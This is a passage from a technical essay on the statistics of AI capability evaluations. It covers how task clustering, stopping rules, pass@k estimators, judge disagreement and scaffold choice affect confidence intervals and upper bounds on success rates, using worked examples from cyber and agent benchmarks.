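The product formula also assumes that every score has the same variance, which is doubtful when weights follow difficulty. In the example with triple weights, if the model never solves any of the five tasks of the most threatening kind, those tasks add nothing to the variance. Applying the variance of the other fifteen to the whole suite would then overstate the variance of the weighted average by a factor of four. Calculating the variance separately for each group of tasks avoids this.

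For a confidence interval around the weighted rate, Franco and colleagues recommend using the effective sample size in the Wilson interval or in a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Evaluators should set the weights before the evaluation starts, because the weights define the average that the score estimates.

### Stopping when the model succeeds

Suppose the developer plans up to fifty attempts per task but moves on as soon as the model succeeds. The tasks the model fails then get the most attempts, though this approach seems efficient if the developer only wants to know whether the model can do each task.

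Of the same twenty tasks, ten are easy, with a 50% success rate, and ten are hard, with a rate of zero. Each easy task takes two attempts on average to reach its one success, while each hard task uses all fifty attempts without succeeding. The developer records about ten successes in 520 attempts, so the pooled rate is 1.9%, although the true average is 25%. If every task had the same p_i, the pooled rate would be about right, because no group of tasks would be over-represented.

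Averaging the task rates doesn't solve this problem. A task solved on the first attempt gets a rate of 100%, one solved on the second gets 50%, and so on. For a task with a true rate of 50%, these values average 69%.

| Estimate | Average result (true value 25%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 1.9% |
| Equal-weight average of task rates | 34.7% |
| First attempt at each task only | 25% |
| Beta-binomial model | about 27% |

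The first attempts give an unbiased estimate because the developer makes them regardless of what happens later. When attempts at every task stop at the first success, no other estimate of p_i is unbiased, so using the later attempts requires a model.

Stopping at the second success instead gives a less noisy estimate that is still unbiased. If the second success comes on attempt K, the first success is equally likely to have come on any of the K − 1 earlier attempts. The first attempt therefore succeeded with probability 1/(K − 1), which serves as the estimate of the task's rate. A task that reaches the limit of fifty attempts with one success gets a rate of 1/50, and one with no successes gets zero. On the easy tasks, this rule needs about four attempts instead of two.

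Models fitted by likelihood, such as the beta-binomial, also remain usable. Two failures followed by a success have probability (1 − p)²p, whether the developer planned exactly three attempts or stopped because of the success. The stopping rule therefore doesn't affect the likelihood estimate of p, provided the rule depends only on recorded results. This is why a beta-binomial forecast can still work when difficult problems get extra attempts. A beta distribution doesn't match the example, where the p_i take only two values, but the resulting error happens to be small.

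Stopping after consistent results also causes bias. Suppose the developer stops after three attempts if all three agree and otherwise makes ten. A task with a true success rate of 10% will have an average measured rate of 5.0%, because the model usually fails the first three attempts and the developer then skips the other seven. A task at 90% will average 95%. These errors may cancel in a balanced suite, but if successes are rare, the rule could halve the suite's measured success rate. The average of the first three attempts at each task would still be unbiased.

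### Bounds when every attempt fails

A rule that stops at the first success never takes effect in a record of failures. More generally, if the rule depends only on the results, the chance of a clean record is the product of the (1 − p_i)^m_i, using the numbers of attempts actually made. The bounds need no correction for stopping, but some of them change when the attempts are unequal:

| 95% upper bound after 1,000 failures | 50 attempts at every task | 95 at ten tasks, 5 at ten |
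|---|---|---|
| Class average, naive | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Class average, beta-binomial with rho = 0.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Class average, least favourable distribution with rho = 0.5 | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Class average, task-level | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Average over these twenty tasks | 0.30% | 2.9% |
| Highest p_i among these twenty tasks | 5.8% | 45.1% |

The task-level bound stays the same because it requires only one failed attempt per task. A task that never ran, perhaps because its environment crashed every time, doesn't count towards the twenty. The naive bound depends only on N, so it doesn't change either.

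The fixed-task bounds change much more. With equal attempts, the naive 0.30% was a valid bound on the average over the twenty tasks. With unequal attempts, it applies only to an average that weights each task by its number of attempts. The plain average could be 2.9%, almost ten times as high, if the model succeeds 5.8% of the time on each of the ten tasks with five attempts and never on the rest. At those rates, there is still a 5% chance that all fifty attempts on the ten tasks fail. For a claim about exactly these tasks, the developer should therefore put any further attempts into the ones it has tested least.

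Weighting by threat also raises the task-level bound. Suppose the five most threatening tasks and the other fifteen are random samples from two classes, and each class counts for half of the score. With no successes on the five tasks, the success rate in the first class could still be as high as 45.1%. If the rate in the second class is zero, the weighted average could be as high as 22.5%. Using the 15 effective tasks from Kish's formula in the zero-success bound would give only 18.1%, which is too low because the formula assumes that both classes have the same average success rate.

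## How does clustering affect pass@k and best-of-k results?

Many evaluators score each task by the model's best attempt instead of averaging over attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It makes sense when somebody can recognise a success, for example because a program passes its tests or an intruder reaches the database.

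All k attempts at task i fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Writing F(k) for the average of this over the class,

F(k) = E[(1 − p_i)^k] and pass@k = 1 − F(k).

With k = 1, pass@k is the average success rate mu. Rupawalla calls the probability that all k attempts succeed pass^k. A bank that wants every payment to be right cares about pass^k, while a company defending its network cares about pass@k because an attacker may need only one success.

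### Estimating pass@k from m attempts

If a model succeeds in c of its m attempts at a task, substituting the measured rate c/m for p_i gives a pass@k estimate of 1 − (1 − c/m)^k. Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this estimate is consistently too low. For a task with a 10% success rate, the true pass@10 is 65%, but the estimate from ten attempts averages only 49%. About a third of the time, all ten attempts fail and the estimate is zero. Runs with more successes than expected raise the average too little to offset these zeros, because the curve flattens as the measured rate rises.

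Chen and colleagues introduced an estimator that avoids the problem:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. Any particular set of k attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so the average over all the sets is an unbiased estimate of that probability. The evaluator then averages the estimates over tasks. The formula requires k to be no larger than m, since nobody can choose 100 attempts from 50.

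### Why the average success rate isn't enough

The formula 1 − (1 − mu)^k, where mu is a model's average success rate, overestimates pass@k when tasks differ in difficulty, because those differences make a run of k failures more likely (an instance of Jensen's inequality). Extra attempts don't help on tasks the model already solves or on tasks it cannot solve.

The beta-binomial model allows for this. The chance that k attempts at a random task all fail is the same product as in the zero-success bound, so

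pass@k = 1 − [beta/(alpha + beta)] × [(beta + 1)/(alpha + beta + 1)] × … × [(beta + k − 1)/(alpha + beta + k − 1)].

Grok's and Sol's results on the conversational tasks in Bank-World show how much the correlation matters:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| rho | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| pass@8 if all tasks were equally hard | 97% | 99% |
| pass@8 from the beta-binomial model | 91% | 58% |
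| Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | 88% | 56% |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 0% | 20% |

The equal-difficulty formula makes the two models look almost identical and overestimates Sol's pass@8 by 43 percentage points. The beta-binomial figures are close to the observed ones, but this is a weak test because both come from the same 200 attempts.

In a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues split their programming problems in half at random, fitted the two parameters to one half and predicted the results on the other, repeating this 50 times for each AI model. The predictions of pass@3 were off by 6.4 percentage points on average. For the share of problems passed in all five runs, the fitted model's predictions were off by 7.9 points, no better than the 7.7 points from carrying over the share observed in the first half. They report that comparison only for the five-run score,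 but chance differences between two halves of about 50 problems would affect pass@3 as well.

The pass@3 errors mostly cancelled when averaged over the 50 splits, leaving an error of about 1 point. This is close to testing the model on its own data, since each problem was in the fitting half in about half of the splits. Still, it suggests that the beta-binomial curve is not systematically wrong on these problems for such a small k. The curve's main practical advantage is that it gives pass@k for every k from two numbers.

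### A block of attempts as one trial

The design effect also applies to pass@k if a block of k attempts counts as one trial, which succeeds if any attempt in it does. Two blocks at the same task have an intraclass correlation of their own. A block at task i fails with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and the variance of this probability across tasks is

E[(1 − p_i)^(2k)] − F(k)² = F(2k) − F(k)².

The total variance of a block's pass/fail score is F(k)(1 − F(k)), so

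block correlation = [F(2k) − F(k)²] / [F(k)(1 − F(k))].

In the long-shot suite described earlier, the model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and none on the rest. Single attempts there have a correlation of only 0.053, but the correlation rises quickly with the size of the block:

| Attempts per block | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block correlation | 0.053 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
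| Blocks in 1,000 attempts at 20 tasks | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Effective number of independent blocks | 279 | 60 | 34 | 20 |

A block of fifty attempts succeeds 99.5% of the time on a solvable task and never on an impossible one, so a second block on the same task would almost certainly repeat the first result. In general, F(k) and F(2k) both approach the share of impossible tasks as k grows. This takes the block correlation to 1, at which point the precision of the estimate depends only on the number of tasks.

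If no task is impossible, the correlation between blocks from the same task can level off below 1 as k grows. If success rates follow a beta distribution, it approaches 2^(−alpha), which is 0.93 when alpha is 0.1 and only 0.25 when alpha is 2. But when k is that large, nearly every block succeeds, so there is little left to estimate. And if k equals m, each task supplies only one block, so this correlation has no effect.

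The estimator of Chen and colleagues varies somewhat less from run to run than an average over separate blocks of k attempts, because it uses every possible set of k attempts. For a task with a 10% success rate, fifty attempts and k = 10, its variance is about a third lower than that of the average of five separate blocks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's exact distribution and variance for a single task with a given success probability. Variance between tasks adds to this, and only more tasks can reduce it.

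### A thousand failures and pass@k

In the running example, the thousand failures form twenty failed blocks of fifty. If the developer drew the tasks independently from the class, the probability of this result is F(50)^20, whatever the correlation or the distribution of the p_i. The 95% upper bound on pass@50 is therefore the task-level bound, 13.9%.

This bound fits pass@50 better than the average success rate, mu. As a bound on mu, it has to allow for the worst case, in which the model either always or never solves each task. No such allowance is needed for pass@50, because the chance of a thousand failures depends only on pass@50.

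For other values of k, the bound depends on how the p_i vary:

| 95% upper bound after 1,000 failures | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally hard | 0.30% | 3.0% | 13.9% | 25.9% | 95% |
| Beta-binomial, rho = 0.3 | 1.9% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 16.5% | 24.6% |
| Beta-binomial, rho = 0.7 | 5.5% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| Every task always or never solved | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

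The first row treats the thousand attempts as independent trials with one success probability. Below k = 50, this gives the lowest bound in each column, which is too low if tasks differ in difficulty. Above k = 50, the order of the bounds reverses. If all tasks are equally hard, each might have a success probability so small that fifty attempts would usually all fail but a thousand would usually include a success. If the model always or never solves each task, it will never solve one it has failed fifty times.

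At a correlation of 0.7, the independent-trials figure of 25.9% for pass@100 is well above the beta-binomial figure of 15.3%. But it is also the only figure in that column that holds for every distribution. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general result. For k = 100, let x be the probability that fifty attempts at a task all fail, so that a hundred all fail with probability x². The average of x² is at least the square of the average of x, which gives

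F(100) ≥ F(50)² ≥ 0.861² = 0.741,

and so pass@100 is at most 25.9%. A developer who doesn't want to assume anything about the p_i should therefore report 13.9% for any k up to 50 and the first row for any larger k. Against an attacker with a thousand attempts, that leaves a bound of 95%, which is almost no reassurance.

The first row is valid at every k for a fixed-task claim, for the same reason that the naive bound is valid for the average success rate on the twenty tasks. From this record, the upper bound on average pass@10 is therefore 3.0% for these tasks, but 13.9% for the class.

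### Beyond the attempts made

The columns for 100 and 1,000 attempts differ so much from row to row because they depend on tasks with very low success probabilities. If a task has a p_i of 0.1%, fifty attempts will all fail 95% of the time, so the developer can hardly distinguish it from an impossible one. Yet a thousand attempts would solve it 63% of the time. If every task in the class were like this, the developer's thousand attempts would all fail in 37% of evaluations.

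Singh and Singh show that n attempts per task reveal nothing about the distribution of p_i beyond the averages of p_i, p_i² and so on up to p_i^n. Since (1 − p)^k is a polynomial of degree k, the results determine pass@k for every k up to n. For larger k, they generally narrow pass@k only to a range, even with unlimited tasks.

The three suites from an earlier section that have the same mu and rho are an example with n = 2. Two attempts at each task would produce zero, one and two successes in the same proportions on all three. But pass@50 is 50% on the long-shot suite, 71% under the beta distribution and 90% on the suite where one task in 82 has a 50% success rate. Even with a million tasks, an evaluator who made two attempts at each could not tell which value was right.

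To see how wide the range is in practice, Singh and Singh used public data from Brown and colleagues, who had run Llama 3 models 10,000 times on each problem in several benchmarks. They calculated which values of pass@1,000 would have been compatible with only 16 or 64 attempts per problem, ignoring the error from having a limited number of problems:

| Benchmark and model | pass@1,000 from the full data | Compatible with 16 attempts | Compatible with 64 attempts |
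|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.5–99.997% | 96.8–96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

Sixty-four attempts are almost enough to determine the answer here if the exact distribution of results is known, but real evaluations have too few tasks to establish that distribution. Singh and Singh also give an interval that is valid for a finite number of tasks, but it is wider than necessary because it uses only the share of tasks with no successes. With 16 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, it would typically run from 58% to 100% for the smaller model.

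A parametric model can estimate pass@k for k larger than the number of runs by assuming how success rates are distributed near zero. In a beta distribution, the parameter alpha controls how many tasks have success rates near zero, and for large k the failure probability F(k) shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−alpha). The parameters that Zhou and colleagues fitted to GPT-4.1 imply a pass@5 of about 71% and a pass@100 of about 83%. They ran each problem five times, so the pass@100 figure depends on the assumed distribution and can't be checked against their data.

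Singh and Singh tested such forecasts by fitting a beta-binomial model to the equivalent of 64 attempts per problem. On three of the four benchmark and model pairs, it overestimated the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts by between 6% and 43%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it underestimated that share by a factor of about 200. Llama solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A beta distribution that fits the 126 easier problems gives almost no probability to a success rate as low as the hard problem's, even though that problem accounts for all of the remaining failures.

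Fitting a trend line to the early part of the pass@k curve is usually worse. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* criticises the common method of fitting a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and they also differ in precision. The early points may also follow a different trend from the later ones. Suppose F(k) is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. A power law fitted through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 would put F(1,000) at 0.5%, but the true value is 5.1%, because the first term dominates at the start and the second shrinks much more slowly.

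In the same paper, beta-binomial forecasts came much closer than the older methods to the results from 10,000 attempts per problem. Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be useful, and argue that the evidence for them is their record of correctly predicting held-out attempts. The developer in the running example can't produce such a record because, with no successes on any task, there is no curve to fit and no later success to predict.

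*Efficient Prediction* also assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same probability of success, above 0 and below 1. This rules out impossible tasks and attackers who change their approach after each failure. None of the bounds in this section cover such attackers, whose chance of success could rise from one attempt to the next.

### Challenges solved at least once

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) uses a best-of-k score for cybersecurity. One of its three cyber evaluations consists of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system or program to recover hidden text. OpenAI regards excelling on all three as necessary but not sufficient for its High cybersecurity rating, so a poor result on one can help rule that rating out.

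The model gets 16 attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which could mean two things. If OpenAI used the estimator of Chen and colleagues, a challenge with one success in 16 attempts would count as 75% solved, and one with two successes as 95% solved. If OpenAI instead took the most favourable 12 of the 16 attempts, any success would count in full and the score would be pass@16. For a challenge that the model solves on 5% of attempts, the expected score is 46% under the first reading and 56% under the second.

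Either way, the number of challenges largely determines how precisely the score describes challenges of this kind in general. If a model failed all 16 attempts at each of 20 randomly drawn challenges, the upper bound on pass@16 would be 13.9%. With 50 failed attempts at each challenge, the upper bound on pass@50 would also be 13.9%. The extra 34 attempts per challenge would not lower the bound, but it would then apply to an attacker who makes 50 attempts instead of 16. With only 16 attempts per challenge, the upper bound on pass@160 would be 78% if it had to hold for every possible distribution of success rates across challenges.

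A best-of-k score is also a poor measure of reliability. Doubling the success rate on a challenge from 25% to 50% would raise pass@12 only from 97% to almost 100%. OpenAI found no material change from the previous Codex model on the capture-the-flag challenges and described this as a result about "peak" performance. To measure consistency, it used pass@1 over three attempts at each of 34 challenges from CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. It reasoned that an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. The new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102.

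Software settings can change which of these scores an evaluator gets. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the documentation for an open-source version of that benchmark, explains that a task counts as solved if any of ten repeats succeeds. If a user changes the number of repeats without specifying this rule, the software averages the repeats instead. On a suite where every task has a 10% success rate, the score would drop from about 65% to about 10%. Even with the any-success rule, five repeats would give 41%, so scores from different numbers of repeats aren't comparable.

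When every task gets the same number of attempts, each task contributes a single result to the count of tasks solved at least once, so the ordinary binomial interval already allows for clustering within tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this OpenAI model solved 19 of 197 challenges in one suite at least once, 7 of 11 long scenarios in another and all 22 in a third. If the tasks in each suite were a random sample from a wider class, the 95% intervals would be 6% to 15% for the first suite and 31% to 89% for the second, and the one-sided 95% lower bound for the third would be 87%. These intervals apply only to the number of attempts the model had. More attempts might well raise the 7 out of 11, but the sample would still be eleven scenarios.

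## What do generalizability theory and the Spearman–Brown formula add?

The formulas so far split a score's variance into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from random variation between runs. A score can also depend on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the grader. Generalizability theory extends this split to any number of sources of variance. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for psychological tests, and Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* followed in 2001.

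*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the theory to essays by 30 students of Chinese at American colleges. Two people and seven language models marked all four pieces that each student wrote. A student's marks depend on ability, the task, the marker, and combinations of these, such as when a marker is unusually strict with one student.

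In this theory, the object of measurement is what the evaluator wants to measure, here the student. Each source of unwanted variation, such as tasks or markers, is a facet. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source and each combination of sources. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the error of a design that nobody has run, such as one with two tasks and five markers. The earlier choice between more tasks and more attempts was a small decision study.

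### The reliability of one task's score

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how a test's reliability grows with its length. In an AI evaluation, it gives the reliability of a task's measured success rate over m attempts. Reliability here means the share of the variance in the measured rates that comes from real differences between tasks. Those differences contribute rho × V, and luck adds (1 − rho) × V/m, so

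reliability = rho / (rho + (1 − rho)/m) = m × rho / (1 + (m − 1)rho).

The denominator on the right is the design effect. At a correlation of 0.3, a single attempt has a reliability of 0.3, and the average of ten has 3/3.7, or 0.81.

A high correlation improves this reliability, yet in the earlier calculations it reduced the effective sample size. Both happen at once. With ten attempts at each of twenty tasks:

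| | rho = 0.3 | rho = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a task's measured success rate | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Effective sample size for the average over new tasks | 54 | 27 |

The two rows have different objects of measurement. An evaluator who wants to rank tasks by their difficulty for the model is measuring tasks, so the differences between tasks are the signal. If repeated attempts at a task nearly always give the same result, a few are enough to place it in the ranking. An evaluator who wants the model's average over new tasks is measuring the model, and the same differences become noise, because a different sample of tasks would have given a different average.

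The effective sample size equals T × reliability / rho. More attempts can raise the reliability only to 1, so the effective sample size cannot exceed T/rho, the limit given earlier.

### "Good" and "poor" correlations

Mustahsan and colleagues call a correlation of at least 0.75 good, one between 0.50 and 0.75 moderate, and anything lower poor. They take these labels from a guideline for reliability research, where the goal is usually to tell patients or other subjects apart. When an evaluator tests one model, the subjects are the tasks. A "good" correlation therefore means that a single attempt distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, not that the evaluation measures the model's general success rate precisely.

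Mustahsan and colleagues also use the correlation to judge how predictable an agent is. A more direct measure is the chance that two attempts at the same randomly chosen task disagree, which is twice the within-task variance:

chance of disagreement = 2 × (1 − rho) × mu(1 − mu).

They give the example of two agents that both succeed 73% of the time, one with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. Two attempts at the same task would have different outcomes 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% for the second. So their advice to prefer the higher correlation works as a tiebreaker between agents with the same success rate on the same tasks.

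It can fail when the success rates differ, as the LeetCode results showed. On GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o had a "poor" correlation of 0.30 and GPT-5 a "moderate" one of 0.63. But GPT-4o was more predictable, because it nearly always failed. The published variances imply a within-task variance of 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two attempts at the same task would disagree about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and about 19% for GPT-5.

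Mustahsan and colleagues also advise developers who replace one component agent with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. This rule can reject a real improvement. Suppose the old agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the new one solves each task 95% of the time. The correlation falls from 1 to 0, although the new agent is clearly better for most purposes. A paired comparison on the same tasks, which they also recommend, is the right way to check whether a gain is real. For judging consistency, the within-task variance is more useful than the correlation, and they advise reporting it too.

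### A score for consistent outcomes

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, has a separate score for consistency. Princeton University's *Methodology* defines it for each task as

1 − (sample variance of the K outcomes) / (r(1 − r) + a tiny constant),

where r is the measured success rate on that task. HAL replaces negative values with 0 and averages over tasks. The description says that the score approaches 0 when outcomes are as variable as possible, which suggests a gradual scale.

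For pass/fail outcomes, a task's score can only be 0 or 1. The squared distances of K zeros and ones from their average r always add up to K × r(1 − r), and the sample variance divides this sum by K − 1. If the runs disagree at all, the ratio of the sample variance to r(1 − r) is therefore K/(K − 1), apart from the tiny constant. This is more than 1, so the score is negative and HAL sets it to 0. If all the runs agree, the sample variance is zero and the score is 1. The average score over tasks is the share of tasks whose runs all agree.

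A task passed in four of five runs therefore gets the same score as one passed in two of five. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task would average 0.82 with two runs per task, 0.59 with five and 0.35 with ten.

The score also doesn't measure the intraclass correlation. If an agent solves every task 99% of the time, its intraclass correlation is zero, but its consistency score over five runs would average 0.95. On the conversational banking tasks discussed earlier, all eight attempts agreed on 16 of the 25 tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol, which would have given it a score of 0.64, and on 3 for Grok 4.7, which would have given it 0.12.

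Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different formula under the same name, the average of (2r − 1)² over tasks. A task passed in four of five runs gets 0.36 and one passed in three of five gets 0.04, so this version does distinguish degrees of disagreement. On average it equals

1 − 4 × within-task variance × (K − 1)/K.

It still changes slightly with the number of runs, but an evaluator can correct for that by replacing (K − 1)/K with 1. On GAIA Level 3, it would be about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, the reverse of their order by rho. Readers need to know which formula produced an "outcome consistency" figure.

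### More questions can't replace more judges

Language models that grade open-ended answers, often called judges, disagree with each other. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine judges score the answers of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration, on questions from three public benchmarks. The design was crossed, meaning every judge scored every system on every question.

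Anand's aim was to rank systems, so the system is the object of measurement. A judge who is strict with everyone doesn't affect a ranking, but a judge who is strict with one system does. For I questions, J judges and R repeats of each judgement, the error variance of a system's relative score is

(system–question)/I + (system–judge)/J + (system–question–judge)/(IJ) + repeat/(IJR).

Each name stands for a variance. For example, the system–judge variance measures how much judges differ in how they treat particular systems. That term isn't divided by I, so adding questions can't reduce it.

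For MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, Anand's figures give a variance of 0.044 for real differences between systems and 0.286 for the system–question term. The reported reliabilities imply about 0.029 for the system–judge term and 0.37 for the last two terms combined. With one repeat, those components predict:

| Questions | Judges | Judgements per system | Reliability of the ranking |
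|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 0.69 |

Four judges and thirty questions do better than one judge with any number of questions.

The limit of 0.60 depends on which judges are included. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. With only the six current models, which Anand treats as the main panel, the limit rises to 0.80. It rises to 0.99 when judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, though this estimate comes from only eleven systems. Pairwise judging also has an order bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

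The limit also depends on the object of measurement. When Anand treated the underlying model as the object instead of the model with its prompt configuration, the nine-judge limit for MT-Bench fell from 0.60 to 0.40, because part of what had counted as a real difference between systems was a difference between prompts.

Repeating one judge doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, with fifty repeats per model on each question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. Taking the majority verdict over repeats removes most of this noise, but the two judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time, and repeating one judge can't resolve that disagreement. The answer pairs were deliberately close in quality, so judges would probably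 be more consistent on ordinary material.

Caching can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In Anand's study, the service that handled the requests at first returned a stored copy of the original response for 99.8% of repeats. Rho measured through such a service would be near 1, however much the model's responses really varied between runs.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern in safety ratings. Three judges rated 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers are safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions accounted for another 12.4%. Adding responses wouldn't reduce either part, so even an unlimited number would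 leave at least 56% of the variance and reduce the standard error by at most a quarter.

Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Messing's full design, with five versions and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. These proportions don't apply to evaluations without a judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the best first step.

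When an evaluator ignores differences between judges, collecting more data can make a confidence interval less reliable. Messing tested this on matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five prompts. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained this average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed the intervals but left them centred on that one judge's verdicts.

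Whether to treat judges as a sample depends on the claim, as it does for tasks. Messing's intervals allow for new judges and prompts, so they are too wide for a claim about the particular panel, with coverage of 99–100%.

### One scaffold for every attempt

A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. If every attempt in an agent evaluation uses the same scaffold, the results don't show how the model would do with another, just as scores from a single judge don't show how another judge would grade the same work.

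Suppose the developer runs one model on T tasks with each of S scaffolds and makes m attempts at every combination. The variance of its average success rate over new tasks and new scaffolds is

task/T + scaffold/S + (task–scaffold)/(TS) + run/(TSm).

A scaffold that lowers performance on every task also lowers this average, whereas a strict judge does not change a ranking, so the formula includes the scaffold's own variance. An evaluator can add prompts or judges to the formula in the same way. If S is 1, adding tasks or attempts does not reduce the scaffold variance.

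As an illustration, take a model that succeeds half of the time overall, with invented variances of 0.15 for tasks, 0.005 for scaffolds, 0.03 for the task–scaffold combination and 0.065 for runs. A scaffold variance of 0.005 means that changing the scaffold typically moves the average by about 7 points. Each design below uses a thousand attempts:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per combination | Standard error if scaffolds are ignored | Actual standard error |
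|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 9.5 points | 11.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 3.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 8.9 points | 9.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2.9 points | 4.3 points |

When an evaluation uses one scaffold, the usual method of resampling tasks understates the error by a fifth for 20 tasks and by three fifths for 200. The design effect doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for attempts that share a task.

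Measured differences between scaffolds can be larger than in this illustration. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on the same 15 customer-service tasks with four scaffolds. GPT-4o passed 40% of the tasks with one scaffold and 67% with another. Each model tried each task only once per scaffold, so luck may explain much of the gap. But all three models did worst with the same scaffold, which would happen by chance only about one time in 16.

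Messing's larger data set covers 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Scores typically shifted by 3.5 points because some scaffolds suited some models better than others. If these shifts are independent between models, they alone give a comparison of two models on one scaffold a 95% margin of error of 9.7 points, however many tasks are used. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between reruns and separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but none remain separated when Messing adds the variation between tasks and scaffolds. The leaderboard's method is appropriate for a claim about those 89 tasks with the scaffold used.

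Scaffold variance also doesn't count as error if the claim is about a particular product. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including all nine on HAL. Rankings of models together with their scaffolds had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of models alone had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the model-only reliabilities by less than 0.10. A company choosing a finished agent can therefore rely on such a ranking much more than a reader who wants to know which underlying model is best.

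Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each HAL benchmark, so their estimates of scaffold variance are based on little data. Their variances are also on the log-odds scale, so they don't belong in the design effect formula. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how uncertain such estimates can be. It compared five models with four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks and found a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Its decision study projected a reliability of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, but that projection depends on the same uncertain variance estimates.

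In the running example, the thousand failures give a task-level bound of 13.9% for the model with the developer's scaffold. The whole evaluation counts as only one observation about other scaffolds. If the developer had drawn that scaffold at random from a class, up to 95% of the class could still produce at least one success in a similar evaluation. With five randomly drawn scaffolds and no successes, the figure would be 45%. An average over scaffolds may also be the wrong target for a safety argument, since an attacker can choose the scaffold that works best.

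The developer could make ten attempts per task with each of five scaffolds instead of fifty with one. If one of the five gives the model a 20% chance of solving some task, the model would succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, whereas fifty attempts with a different scaffold might all fail. But if the chance is only 2%, ten attempts with the right scaffold would produce a success just 18% of the time, compared with the 64% calculated earlier for fifty.
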